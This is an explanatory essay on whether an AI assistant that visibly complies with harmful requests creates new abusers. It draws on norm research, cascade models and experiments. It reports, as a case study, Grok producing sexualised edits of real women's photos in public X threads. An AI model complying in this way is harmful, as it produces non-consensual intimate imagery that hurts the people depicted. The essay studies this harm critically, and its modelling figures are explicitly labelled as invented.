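# Does an AI model that visibly complies with harmful requests create more people who make them?

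## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

AI assistants are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language by producing text, images or both. Most people use them in private, where nobody else sees the exchange. A few social media companies have also put an assistant into their public conversations. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can tag Grok, xAI's assistant, under any post, and Grok replies in the thread, where others can read the answer. X introduced this feature on 7 March 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes it as an exception among platform assistants, most of which still answer one person at a time.

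Public replies from AI assistants are still the exception, but they are spreading. In 2026 Meta began testing an assistant account that replies publicly on Threads, its rival to X, for users in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. Meta also offers the assistant in private. Only the person asking sees the reply in WhatsApp "side chats", and by July 2026 every Threads user could send the assistant a direct message (Fielding, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, 2026). Meta can therefore show the same answer to one person or to many.

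When an AI assistant answers a request in public, onlookers can see what the user wanted and whether the assistant provided it. Visible permissiveness is compliance with harmful requests that people other than the requester can see. For example, a user asks for a sexualised picture of a real woman who has just posted a holiday photograph, and the assistant produces it in the thread. Grok did this on X in 2025 and 2026. The question is whether such compliance turns more people into abusers, or only serves people who already wanted to abuse others and had done so, or would have done so, elsewhere.

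The size of the audience varies widely. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects 182,707 threads, with nearly 1.1 million posts, from public conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 impressions (the number of times X displays a post) and no likes, reposts or replies, probably because about four in five requests are inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look. A typical public reply is therefore not much more visible than a private one. But the median is a poor guide to total exposure, because a single reply displayed 440,000 times would have as many impressions as ten thousand median replies. An abusive picture of a celebrity is more likely to get that much attention than an answer to a question about a surname.

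### A chain of four links

The norm-signal hypothesis is the claim that visible permissiveness changes beliefs about what is common or accepted, and so creates new abusive users. For it to be true, four things have to happen in order:

1. Exposure: people see the model comply with a harmful request.
2. Belief: they revise their view of how common such requests are, or of how far other people accept them.
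3. Behaviour: some people who would not have asked now ask.
4. Total harm: the sum of harm rises, counting every tool and every place where the abuse could happen.

Any step in this chain can fail. Seeing a post won't change how common someone thinks this material is if they already assume the internet is full of it, and a person who does conclude that it is common may be disgusted and report the post. New requests on X also need not mean more abuse overall, because the people making them may have stopped using a specialised app that did the same job. This is displacement, in which abuse moves from one place or tool to another without a fall in the total. Displacement can still make things worse for the victim, because a picture posted under her own photograph, in front of her friends, may hurt more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. Total harm could then rise without any new abusers,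 which would not support the hypothesis.

The main competing explanation is latent demand, a wish to do something harmful that a person already has but has not acted on. On this account, the assistant only gives the means to people who already wanted to abuse it. But creating abusers and serving existing ones can be hard to separate. A man might have a faint wish to make such a picture but hold back because he thinks everyone he knows would be appalled. He then sees a dozen strangers do it in public, decides that people don't mind, and does it too. His wish was latent demand, but he still counts in favour of the norm-signal hypothesis, which requires that a changed belief about other people led him to act, not that his wish was new.

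Even if each step from seeing abuse to imitating it is unlikely, the effect can add up across a large audience. To use invented numbers, if a million people see an abusive exchange, one in twenty revises a belief, and one in five hundred of those goes on to ask for something similar, the result is a hundred new abusers. That is too few for an ordinary survey to detect, though the people they target would notice. Formal models treat such quantities more rigorously, but this arithmetic already shows why "almost nobody would be influenced by that" is a weak objection when the audience is large.

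### Two kinds of norm

Social psychologists distinguish between believing that a behaviour is common and believing that it is accepted. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, drew this distinction in the form most later work uses. A descriptive norm is a belief about what other people commonly do. It influences behaviour because what most people do is probably sensible, and copying them saves the trouble of working it out. An injunctive norm is a belief about what other people, or those in charge, approve of. It influences behaviour through the prospect of social reward or punishment.

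Injunctive and descriptive norms usually agree, since people mostly do what they approve of. Littering is an everyday exception. A driver walking through a car park strewn with handbills and paper cups knows that nearly everyone disapproves of littering (the injunctive norm), but can also see that plenty of people have done it anyway (the descriptive norm).

A public assistant can affect both beliefs with one reply. The request shows onlookers that another person wanted this, which is evidence for the descriptive norm. The compliance is evidence for the injunctive norm, because a large company's product complied on a platform that could have prevented it. It is unclear how strongly onlookers draw that second inference, since they may see the reply as the company's judgment of what is acceptable or as the automatic output of a machine.

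A public refusal makes the two norms conflict, much as the littered car park does. Onlookers still learn that somebody made the request, but also that the assistant refused it. A thread full of refused requests could therefore lead people to believe that the abuse is both more common and less acceptable than they had thought, and it isn't obvious which belief would affect their behaviour more.

Cialdini and colleagues complicate the hypothesis further by arguing that norms influence people mainly when something draws their attention to them. One piece of litter on a clean floor may make a passer-by notice how clean the floor is. Similarly, a single abusive exchange in an otherwise decent thread might remind readers that most people there behave well. The danger would then come from such exchanges accumulating.

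### Refusals and defaults

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request. Some replies are borderline, such as when the model declines to make a requested picture but offers a harmless one, or produces a milder version of what the user wanted. A count of refusals depends on how researchers classify these replies.

A default is how an assistant behaves when no user or operator (a business that builds a product on the model) has set it otherwise. The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI separates defaults, which it calls "overridable starting points", from hard rules that neither users nor operators can lift. For example, the model avoids abuse by default but should generally mock a user who asks it to, whereas it should refuse to help with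 a bomb whatever the user says. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the distinction between defaults and hard rules probably still holds.

Defaults matter more in public than in private because onlookers see the assistant's reply without seeing what led to it. The user may have spent ten messages coaxing the assistant, or the operator may have switched on a permissive mode. A stranger who sees only the reply may well assume the assistant ordinarily answers that way.

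### What else a public yes can convey

A rise in harmful requests after a model visibly complies would not by itself show that norms had changed. Onlookers learn at least four other things from seeing a model comply, and each could lead people to make requests without changing their view of what is common or decent.

People who see a model comply with a harmful request learn that such requests work. Many people assume that a mainstream assistant will refuse to undress a stranger in a photo, so they never try. Seeing one successful example removes that assumption.

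They also learn how to ask, because they can copy the wording and the handle to tag from the thread. Someone whose own requests were refused may have needed only a phrase that works.

A compliant model also reduces the effort needed to get an edited image. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes, and the user needs no new software or skill with images. Someone who would lose interest during an evening of learning to use an image editor can still act on a passing impulse by typing one line. Requesters may also face less social backlash. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) reports that people who corrected others through Grok did not draw the personal attacks that direct corrections often drew. It suggests that readers see such a reply more as a third party's evaluation than as a confrontation between two people.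 This is a correlation, and correcting a falsehood is very different from abuse. But if responsibility blurs in the same way for abusive requests, people who make them in public would face less backlash.

Finally, onlookers can see that nobody is punished, because the account that made the request is still posting the next day. A person who thinks the act is wrong, and knows that most others agree, may still do it because the risk looks small.

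These explanations are hard to separate from norms even in theory. People follow a descriptive norm partly because what others do is evidence of what works. The absence of punishment is also a hint about what those in charge approve of, which makes it partly an injunctive signal. Cialdini and colleagues faced a version of this problem when studying litter, because people might copy an unpunished litterer without considering what most people do. To isolate the norm, a study has to change what people believe about others while holding fixed what they know about the tool, its price and the risk of being caught.

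### Requests, people and outputs

A claim that abuse "went up" can mean a rise in any of three numbers: requests made, people making them, or harmful outputs the model produced. The number of requests equals the number of people multiplied by the average number of requests each person makes. If each granted request yields one picture, the number of outputs equals the number of requests multiplied by the share the assistant grants. One number can rise while another falls, as these invented figures show.

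| Situation | People | Requests per person | Total requests | Share granted | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Stricter model, more people asking | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Same people, asking more often | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 |

The norm-signal hypothesis is mainly a claim about people, so a count of harmful images cannot confirm it. With a stricter model, outputs can fall by half while the number of would-be abusers grows by half. Outputs can also double because the same people ask more often, without anyone new joining them. A rise in the number of people on one platform isn't enough either, because the newcomers may have already made such requests on another.

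Real data seldom give all three quantities. Bobek and colleagues studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, in which 76.8% of users appeared once and the busiest 1% made 8.56% of the requests. A random sample of replies makes users look more occasional than they are, since a person who asked ten times may appear only once, so these figures don't establish that requests are a fair stand-in for people. The same team classed 0.4% of requests as harassment, or roughly 700, but that figure doesn't show how many people made those requests or how many of them Grok granted. It may also miss some abuse, because the team gave each request a single label and treated image generation as a separate category.

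### Two ways of finding a cause

In a randomised experiment, the researcher randomly assigns some people to see something, such as a thread in which an assistant complies, and others to see a different version or nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so if they later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference is an effect of what they saw.

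In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control, such as a new law or a sudden change in a platform's rules, affects some people and not others. The researcher compares the two groups before and after the event. This comparison depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

Experiments and natural experiments tend to measure different parts of the chain. Researchers can randomise what people see and then ask what they believe, but they cannot ethically ask them to make sexualised pictures of strangers, so experiments mostly provide evidence about belief and about mild or simulated misconduct. Natural experiments can capture real abuse on a large scale, but they provide much weaker evidence about why it changed, because a new rule usually alters what is possible, what is risky and what seems acceptable at the same time.

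## How one public answer could bring in more abusers: models and rival explanations

If seeing an assistant grant an abusive request leads even a few onlookers to make similar requests, other people may see those granted and copy them in turn. How far this spreads depends on how people's decisions affect one another, which is hard to judge by intuition. Two simple models show what would follow if some onlookers copied abuse, though neither is evidence that they do.

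### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people milling around a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The threshold is the point where the benefits of joining outweigh the risks, which fall as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

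Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number, where a threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

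In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and a share r is rioting now, then the share rioting in the next round is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation (the spread of thresholds around the average) was below about 12.2, the riot stopped at around six people or fewer. Just above 12.2, almost everyone joined.

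So two platforms with nearly identical users could end up with very different amounts of abuse, and abuse on a single platform could rise sharply without its users becoming worse people. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He was arguing against sociologists who took mass participation as a sign that participants had come to share a norm. A person's threshold can reflect only the risk of punishment, so even a large increase in abusive requests need not mean that norms have changed.

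Who is asking also matters. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting, so he stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Similarly, a request from an account that someone follows may count for more than a stranger's.

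The one-person result depends on everyone following their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people act slightly too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution at its critical point. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the small errors, the cascades reached everyone within about 25 rounds, or about ten in groups of 1,000. Errors could also start a cascade in a group that had too few instigators. On a platform with millions of users, somebody will eventually make the first abusive request, so a lack of instigators offers little protection.

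The simulated people respond to the share of the group that has joined. Onlookers on a social platform can't easily see that share, because people who read an abusive thread and decide against copying it leave no trace. Onlookers may instead respond to the number of requests, and a given number is easier to reach on a large platform.

### A branching model

Threshold models explain sudden jumps, but they are awkward for estimating the effect of a stricter assistant. The basic reproduction number, used in epidemiology, is more convenient. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024) defines it as the average number of infections caused by one infected member of a population in which everyone else is susceptible. The equivalent here is the average number of new requests that one request causes.

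Suppose each public output has k viewers on average, each viewer has a chance p of making a first request because of it, and the model complies with a fraction c of requests. One request then produces c outputs on average, which reach kc viewers, who make R = kpc new requests. Those requests lead to R² more, then R³, and so on. If R is below 1, total requests equal the initial number multiplied by 1/(1 − R).

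Here is the calculation with invented numbers: 1,000 initial requests, k = 200 and p = 0.002, for a permissive and a strict assistant.

| | Permissive (c = 0.9) | Strict (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Multiplier, 1/(1 − R) | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Total requests | 1,563 | 1,136 |
| Harmful outputs | 1,406 | 341 |

Cutting compliance from 90% to 30% reduces outputs by about 76%. If the number of people asking had stayed the same, outputs would have fallen by 67%, to 469. The recruitment effect accounts for the further drop of 128, because fewer people see a successful request and then make one themselves.

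The result is very sensitive to p. If p were ten times smaller, outputs would fall by 67.5%, which no real dataset could distinguish from the fall expected with no recruitment. If p were twice as large, they would fall by 88%. If the permissive assistant persuaded more than one viewer in 180, R would exceed 1 and requests would keep growing until few persuadable people were left. The closest thing to a measurement of p is an elasticity estimated in experiments, which is the percentage change in abuse for a 1% change in exposure to abuse.

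For comparison, *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion* (Kucharski, 2016) estimated reproduction numbers (R) of 1.9 to 2.5 for four crazes that spread on British social media in 2014 and 2015, including the ice bucket challenge. But participants in those crazes nominated the next participants by name, which doesn't happen to readers of an abusive thread, and taking part was usually something to be proud of. An R well below 1 therefore seems more likely for abuse, though this is a guess based on how the crazes worked.

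The relevant k is the mean number of viewers, not the median. If every impression were a different viewer, a reply with Grok's median of 44 impressions would recruit 0.09 people on average at p = 0.002, and one with 440,000 would recruit 880. If recruitment happens at all, most of it probably comes from a few widely seen threads.

A constant p is also a simplification. Centola found that people were more likely to adopt a health behaviour online once several of their friends had, and *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (2021) builds this result into its model. If abuse works the same way, a single output recruits almost nobody, and p rises as outputs accumulate. Reducing compliance would then lower p as well as c, and the recruitment effect would be larger than in the table. Other models include people who see harmful content and actively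 reject it. *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) describes one but notes that researchers have mostly applied such models to rumours and misinformation and have done little work on toxic behaviour.

More importantly, p covers copying a request for any reason. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), most abusive requests to Grok on X are for edits to an image of a real person, so p includes viewers who have only learned the method. The norm-signal hypothesis requires much of p to come from viewers whose beliefs about other people have changed.

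### Mistaking a visible minority for the majority

Such beliefs are often wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early survey of white fraternity members by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them because those in favour believed they were outnumbered.

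People in large groups are prone to this error because they can't observe every member, and the most visible members are often untypical. At Vassar College, a vocal minority of very liberal students and staff led students to overestimate how liberal their peers were. An abusive thread is an even more skewed sample because it shows everyone who makes a request but not the people who read it with disgust and scroll on. If 20 people ask and 5,000 look on in silence, a reader may assume that the 20 are typical and that the rest approve. Bystanders to an emergency make a similar mistake when each takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

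News coverage can add to the problem. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) argue that if the media often highlight discrimination but rarely report the widespread support for diversity, their audience will wrongly conclude that most Americans don't consider diversity important. Reports on AI-made abuse could mislead people in the same way if they give the number of images but not how many people object to them.

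Visible permissiveness could also draw in abusers by correcting their overestimates of how much others disapprove. A man who holds back because he expects to be condemned may be right to conclude, from a run of public requests, that many others see little wrong with them. Sunstein (1996) argued in *Social Norms and Social Roles* that social conditions are often fragile because they can depend on norms that people have little allegiance to. Publicising what most people think would discourage abuse if most people disapprove strongly, but could backfire if they don't.

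### What people infer from a rule

An assistant's default is a kind of rule, and people may learn from a rule as well as be restricted by it. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) distinguished using law to control behaviour directly from using it to make statements, which can change norms. A refused user loses only the requested picture, so any effect a refusal has on people who could easily get the picture elsewhere is likely to come from the statement it makes.

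Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each person chooses whether to behave well, which in this case means not making the request. With some letters changed, a person behaves well if

vh − g + y + Δ ≥ 0.

Here v is how much the person cares about others, h is the harm avoided, g is what the person gives up by behaving well, and y is any reward for behaving well or penalty for not. Δ is the reputational gain, the difference in esteem between people who behave well and people who don't.

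Δ depends on what people believe others do. When nearly everyone refrains, an offender looks like one of the worst people around, and the stigma is severe. If onlookers come to think that a third of users make such requests, the typical requester looks more ordinary. Δ shrinks, and people who were close to asking start to ask, which reduces the stigma further. A descriptive norm can thus create new abusers even if nobody's tastes change. Bénabou and Tirole show that this feedback applies to ordinary decency, which only the worst people fail at. For rare and admirable acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, the feedback works in the opposite direction.

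The model also covers what people infer from the rule itself. Lawmakers often know things that citizens don't, so the effect of a tough rule depends on what citizens infer from it. They may infer that the act does great harm, which makes people who care about others less willing to do it, or that many people are already doing it, which weakens the stigma. An AI company sees every request its assistant receives, so users could plausibly draw either conclusion from a sudden clampdown. They might even take a lax rule as a sign that few people misbehave, though that is hard to believe when they can see people misbehaving under it.

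Bénabou and Tirole apply similar reasoning to broken windows. A town that quickly repairs them hides evidence that residents don't care, provided people notice the intact windows more than the repairs. Deleting an abusive exchange is like repairing a window. A public refusal is only partly like a repair, because the request stays visible.

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, found experimentally that laws can shift what people consider acceptable. They asked 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China about acts on either side of a legal limit. An earlier version of the same title by Lane and Nosenzo, with about 800 subjects, found that laws often had this effect, but not always. It is unclear whether a chatbot's behaviour has anything like the authority of a law. Users who think a company cares only about engagement may not take its rules as a sign of what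 society accepts.

A single reply probably has little effect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval, which no individual can change alone. A refusal would count as disapproval under this definition, but one refusal is not a pattern. A default that governs millions of replies is much closer to being a norm.

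Norms can also change the risk of getting caught. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model (*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*), law-breaking depends on norms because the authorities rely partly on private citizens to report it. Likewise, if abuse starts to look normal and witnesses stop reporting it, the risk falls even for people whose own view of abuse hasn't changed.

### Explanations that don't need a change in norms

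The simplest rival explanation is that tastes are fixed. Some people want synthetic intimate imagery (AI-made sexualised images of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent) and already make it or ask for it, and seeing them do so doesn't lead anyone else to start. In the branching model, this means p is zero and outputs fall in proportion to compliance, so a drop in compliance from 90% to 30% reduces outputs by 67%. This explanation fits the fact that most people who see an abusive request don't copy it. It would be easy to refute if it were wrong, because it rules out any rise in the number of people making or requesting this imagery who had never done so anywhere before.

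Latent demand could still produce new abusers. People act when the benefit outweighs the money, effort and risk involved, so reducing any of these brings in people whose wish was too weak before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people would get some satisfaction from making such a picture. Perhaps 100 of them want it enough to spend an evening with specialised software, while perhaps 2,000 want it enough to type one line. The additional 1,900 are new abusers, even though their beliefs about what other people do or accept haven't changed. Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* draws a related contrast between people who treat a legal sanction as a price and people who have made the obligation part of their own values. Making the picture easier to produce should mostly attract the first group.

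Seeing a request succeed is also how many people learn that abuse has become easier. To separate this effect from a change in norms, a study could privately tell one group that the tool works and show another group strangers using it. If both groups then make the same number of requests, norms had no additional effect.

Displacement occurs when existing abusers move from one service to another. Suppose 500 people make their first abusive request on a platform after its assistant becomes permissive, but 400 of them switched from a specialised app where they did the same thing. Only 100 are new abusers, so a count of newcomers to the platform is five times too high. The same error can make a restriction look more effective than it is, since a fall of 500 abusers on the platform may include 400 who have gone back to the app. The share who move depends on how good the alternatives are, and data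 from before and after actual rule changes can help to measure it.

Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, and it can make a thing more attractive once it is banned. It should be strongest among people who already had the freedom and valued it. Refusing from the day of launch should therefore provoke less defiance than starting to refuse after users have made such pictures for months, because users who never expected the assistant to comply lose nothing when it refuses.

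To include reactance in the branching model, let q be the chance that seeing a refused request leads a viewer to make a first request. Then R = k(cp + (1 − c)q). Suppose a refusal is twice as likely as compliance to prompt a first request, so that q = 0.004, and keep the other invented numbers. When compliance falls from 90% to 30%, total requests rise by 75%, from 1,786 to 3,125, but harmful outputs fall by 42%, from 1,607 to 938. In this model, lowering compliance always reduces harmful outputs as long as kq is below 1, meaning that each refused request prompts fewer than one new request on average.

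That result covers only one platform. If half of the refused requesters got their picture from another tool, the total would rise from about 1,700 to about 2,030. Reactance alone is therefore a weak argument against refusing, but a stronger one when good substitutes are easy to reach.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen after a restriction. If people are drawn in because abuse is easy, the attraction should end as soon as it becomes harder again, but beliefs about others may take much longer to recover. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in England and Wales, where evasion was about 3% before the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990. It then rose to about 15%, and was still above its old level in 2009, although the government had dropped the tax in 1993. Tax evasion is very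 different from sexual abuse, but if abuse declined as slowly after an assistant became strict, ease alone would be unlikely to explain it.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. Several could be true at once, and comparing public and private replies is informative only if people know equally well that both will work.

| Explanation | New versus repeat requesters | Public versus private replies | Activity after a restriction |
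|---|---|---|---|
| Norm signal | More first-time abusers, especially among people who saw others succeed | Public compliance recruits more people than equally permissive private compliance | Falls gradually, because beliefs about others outlast the rule |
| Fixed tastes | The same people as before, though they may ask more often | No difference in who asks | Outputs fall with the compliance rate; the number of people who want them stays the same |
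| Latent demand released by lower cost | More first-time abusers as soon as the cost falls, whether or not they saw others | Private compliance attracts at least as many, since nobody is watching | Falls quickly once the cost rises again |
| Displacement | New to the platform, but with a history of abuse elsewhere | Requesters move to whichever is easier; the total stays the same | Falls on the platform and rises by a similar amount elsewhere |
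| Reactance | More requests from people who had used the feature or felt entitled to it | A public refusal provokes more people than a private one | Requests rise at first, then fade as people get used to the rule |

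## Experiments that change what people think is common or allowed

Most experiments on norms and misconduct concern small offences, such as dropping litter or leaving a rude comment. The researcher changes how a place looks, or the information on a notice, and counts how many people then break a rule. These experiments can show whether beliefs about other people affect misconduct, but they are a poor guide to the size of any effect on abuse.

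### Litter

Cialdini and colleagues ran their first experiment on 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital car park. They either cleaned the floor or scattered rubbish on it, and they tucked a handbill under every windscreen wiper. In the littered car park, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The gap was widest among drivers who had just seen an accomplice of the researchers drop a handbill (54% compared with 6%).

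People might also litter more on a dirty floor because a handbill does less damage there, or because they are copying a litterer, rather than because of norms. To separate these explanations, the team put a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place. That piece should make littering more likely if people care about damage or imitate others, but less likely if they follow the descriptive norm, because it draws attention to how clean the rest of the floor is.

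On a path in an amusement park, 18% of visitors littered when the path was clean, 10% when there was one handbill on it and about 40% when there were sixteen. The drop from 18% to 10% could have been chance, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 484 residents of a women's dormitory and a more conspicuous piece of litter, a hollowed-out watermelon rind. Of these residents, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when the rind was the only litter and 26.7% when other rubbish surrounded it.

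That result has not held up well. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones, but their results for a single piece of litter went in the opposite direction to those of Cialdini and colleagues. In *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing* (2021), Cialdini and Jacobson replied that the new findings fit poorly with much other research on norms. The difference between clean and littered places has held up so far, but it is also the finding with the most rival explanations. There is little evidence that a single abusive exchange would remind readers how decently everyone else behaves. Many such exchanges together still look dangerous, though perhaps not because they change what people think is common or allowed. Someone may instead feel that one more fake picture adds little to the fifty already under a woman's post.

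Another of the littering experiments grew out of a chance observation. On a windy day, litter in the car park blew into a neat line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it there, and almost nobody added to it. The team then compared scattered litter with the same amount swept into three piles. Both showed that many people litter, but the piles also showed that somebody minded. Among drivers who saw an accomplice drop a handbill, 45% littered when the litter was scattered and 18% when it was in piles.

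However, only 59 drivers saw the accomplice. Some may also have held back to avoid resembling the accomplice, since littering in front of neatly swept piles looks obnoxious. Among drivers who saw no accomplice, the piles made almost no difference (29% against 33%). Follow-up work gives stronger evidence that signals of disapproval reduce littering. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993), drawing attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, even when people had received the reminder somewhere else. Drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much narrower effect.

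### Stolen wood

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were taking an estimated ton or more of fossilised wood a month, and the park posted signs telling them so. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) tested whether such signs might increase theft. They placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, put one of four signs at the entrance to each path, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. About 2,650 visitors passed through over five weekends.

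| Message on the sign | Pieces laid out | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 1.67% |

The figures are weaker evidence that publicising theft encourages it than they first appear. The sign about many past thieves did worse than the average of the other three (4.00%), but that average includes the "please don't" sign, which did unusually well. The difference between the theft sign and the sign about the law-abiding majority was small enough to be chance (p = 0.17). Every path had a sign, so the theft message may have increased theft or merely failed to prevent it. The percentages also represent only 19 stolen pieces in the worst case and five in the best, and one family could account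 for several of them.

There is better evidence that a blunt prohibition deters people more than a gentle request does. The "please don't" sign showed a thief's hand behind a red bar, while the "please leave" sign showed a visitor taking a photograph, and the difference in theft between them was unlikely to be due to chance. If the same is true of assistants, a plain refusal would discourage onlookers more than a polite change of subject. The park experiment also gives companies a reason to be careful about announcing how many abusive requests they have blocked. Cialdini and colleagues write that a complaint about how many people do something undesirable carries a second message, "Look at all the people who are doing it."

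### Disorder that spreads from one rule to another

A user who watches an assistant undress a stranger in an image might conclude that the platform's other rules are loose too. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested a version of this idea in *The Spreading of Disorder*, using field experiments in Groningen, the Netherlands. In one, they hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. 33% of cyclists threw the flyer on the ground when the wall was clean, and 69% did when it had graffiti on it. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a postbox with a five-euro note visible inside. 13% of passersby stole it when the postbox was clean, and 27% did when it had graffiti on it.

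These are large effects, and theft is a more serious offence than littering. But Wicherts and Bakker (2014) criticised the team's field research for confounding, possible observer bias and its statistics. In three further field experiments, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) also found that disorder led people to break other rules. They varied what people stood to gain by misbehaving, and found the effect only when little was at stake. People who publicly abuse a named person can lose friends or a job, so disorder may have less influence on such abuse than on littering.

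Keuschnigg and Wolbring's explanation for their results is that people who see graffiti infer that nobody is watching the place and that they are therefore unlikely to be punished.

### A court ruling and an election

When an assistant complies, onlookers learn something about the company behind it as well as what other individuals have done, so signals from institutions are a closer comparison than litter. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people perceived greater support for same-sex marriage among Americans, but their own attitudes stayed the same. In a separate experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely shifted both participants' perception of the norm and their own attitudes.

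An institution can therefore change what people believe about one another within weeks, without first persuading them. This supports the second link in the chain, from exposure to belief. The survey had no comparison group of Americans who missed the news, so other events that summer may have contributed. It also measured beliefs, not conduct. A court has an authority that a software company lacks, and almost everyone heard about this ruling, whereas most people will never see a given reply from an assistant.

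Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, also measured behaviour. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, they recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win, and offered them a small payment for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised some participants anonymity and told others that a researcher might contact them about their answers. A little over half of the first group authorised the donation, but only about a third of the second group did. The gap disappeared among participants who were first told that Trump was almost certain to win their state, and also when the researchers repeated the experiment after the election.

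The news made people more willing to act on a xenophobic view in front of others, but not in private. They already had the wish to act on it, and a changed belief about other people removed their reason for hiding it. The norm-signal hypothesis allows for this mixture of latent demand and norms.

Whether a norm signal creates new abusers depends heavily on whether people could already act in private. Someone who already makes fake nudes on his own computer is not a new abuser when he starts asking for them in public, but someone who only knows how to use the public assistant, and was too ashamed to ask it, becomes one when the shame goes. The donation experiment resembles the first case because every participant could have had a private option. It is therefore better evidence that norm signals bring hidden misconduct into the open than that they increase the total. An election is also a much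 stronger signal than a chatbot's reply, since it reveals what millions of people chose.

### Comment threads with the hostility removed

Online experiments come closer to what users of a public assistant see. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, built a German-language forum and paid 180 people to comment on nine pictures about refugees, feminism, gay and transgender rights, and poverty. Each participant saw a thread of comments that the researchers had collected earlier. In the baseline version, two of the six comments were friendly, two neutral and two hostile. In the censored version, the researchers left out the hostile comments without telling participants, and in the extremely censored version they kept only friendly ones. In the counter-speech version, the hostile comments stayed, with replies from other users objecting to them.

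Three raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen scored each new comment from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). Removing the hostile comments lowered the average score by 0.39 points, and removing the neutral ones too made no further difference. Counter-speech lowered it by 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. Although censoring lowered the average only slightly, the number of comments scoring 7 or above fell from 24 in the baseline version to four in the censored one.

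The team also counted how many people wrote hostile comments, which is the measure needed to test the norm-signal hypothesis. Eleven of the 47 people in the baseline group wrote at least one, compared with three of the 46 in the censored group. The team assigned people to the versions at random and required a comment on every picture, so the difference can't be explained by hostile people avoiding the politer threads. This is evidence that what people see others do affects how they behave.

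The groups are so small that a few people can determine the result. One person wrote seven of the 15 hostile comments in the extremely censored group. The experiment also required people to comment, which rules out the most common reaction to a hostile thread, saying nothing. It can therefore show that a person who is going to comment will be nastier among nasty comments, but not whether a silent reader would start commenting.

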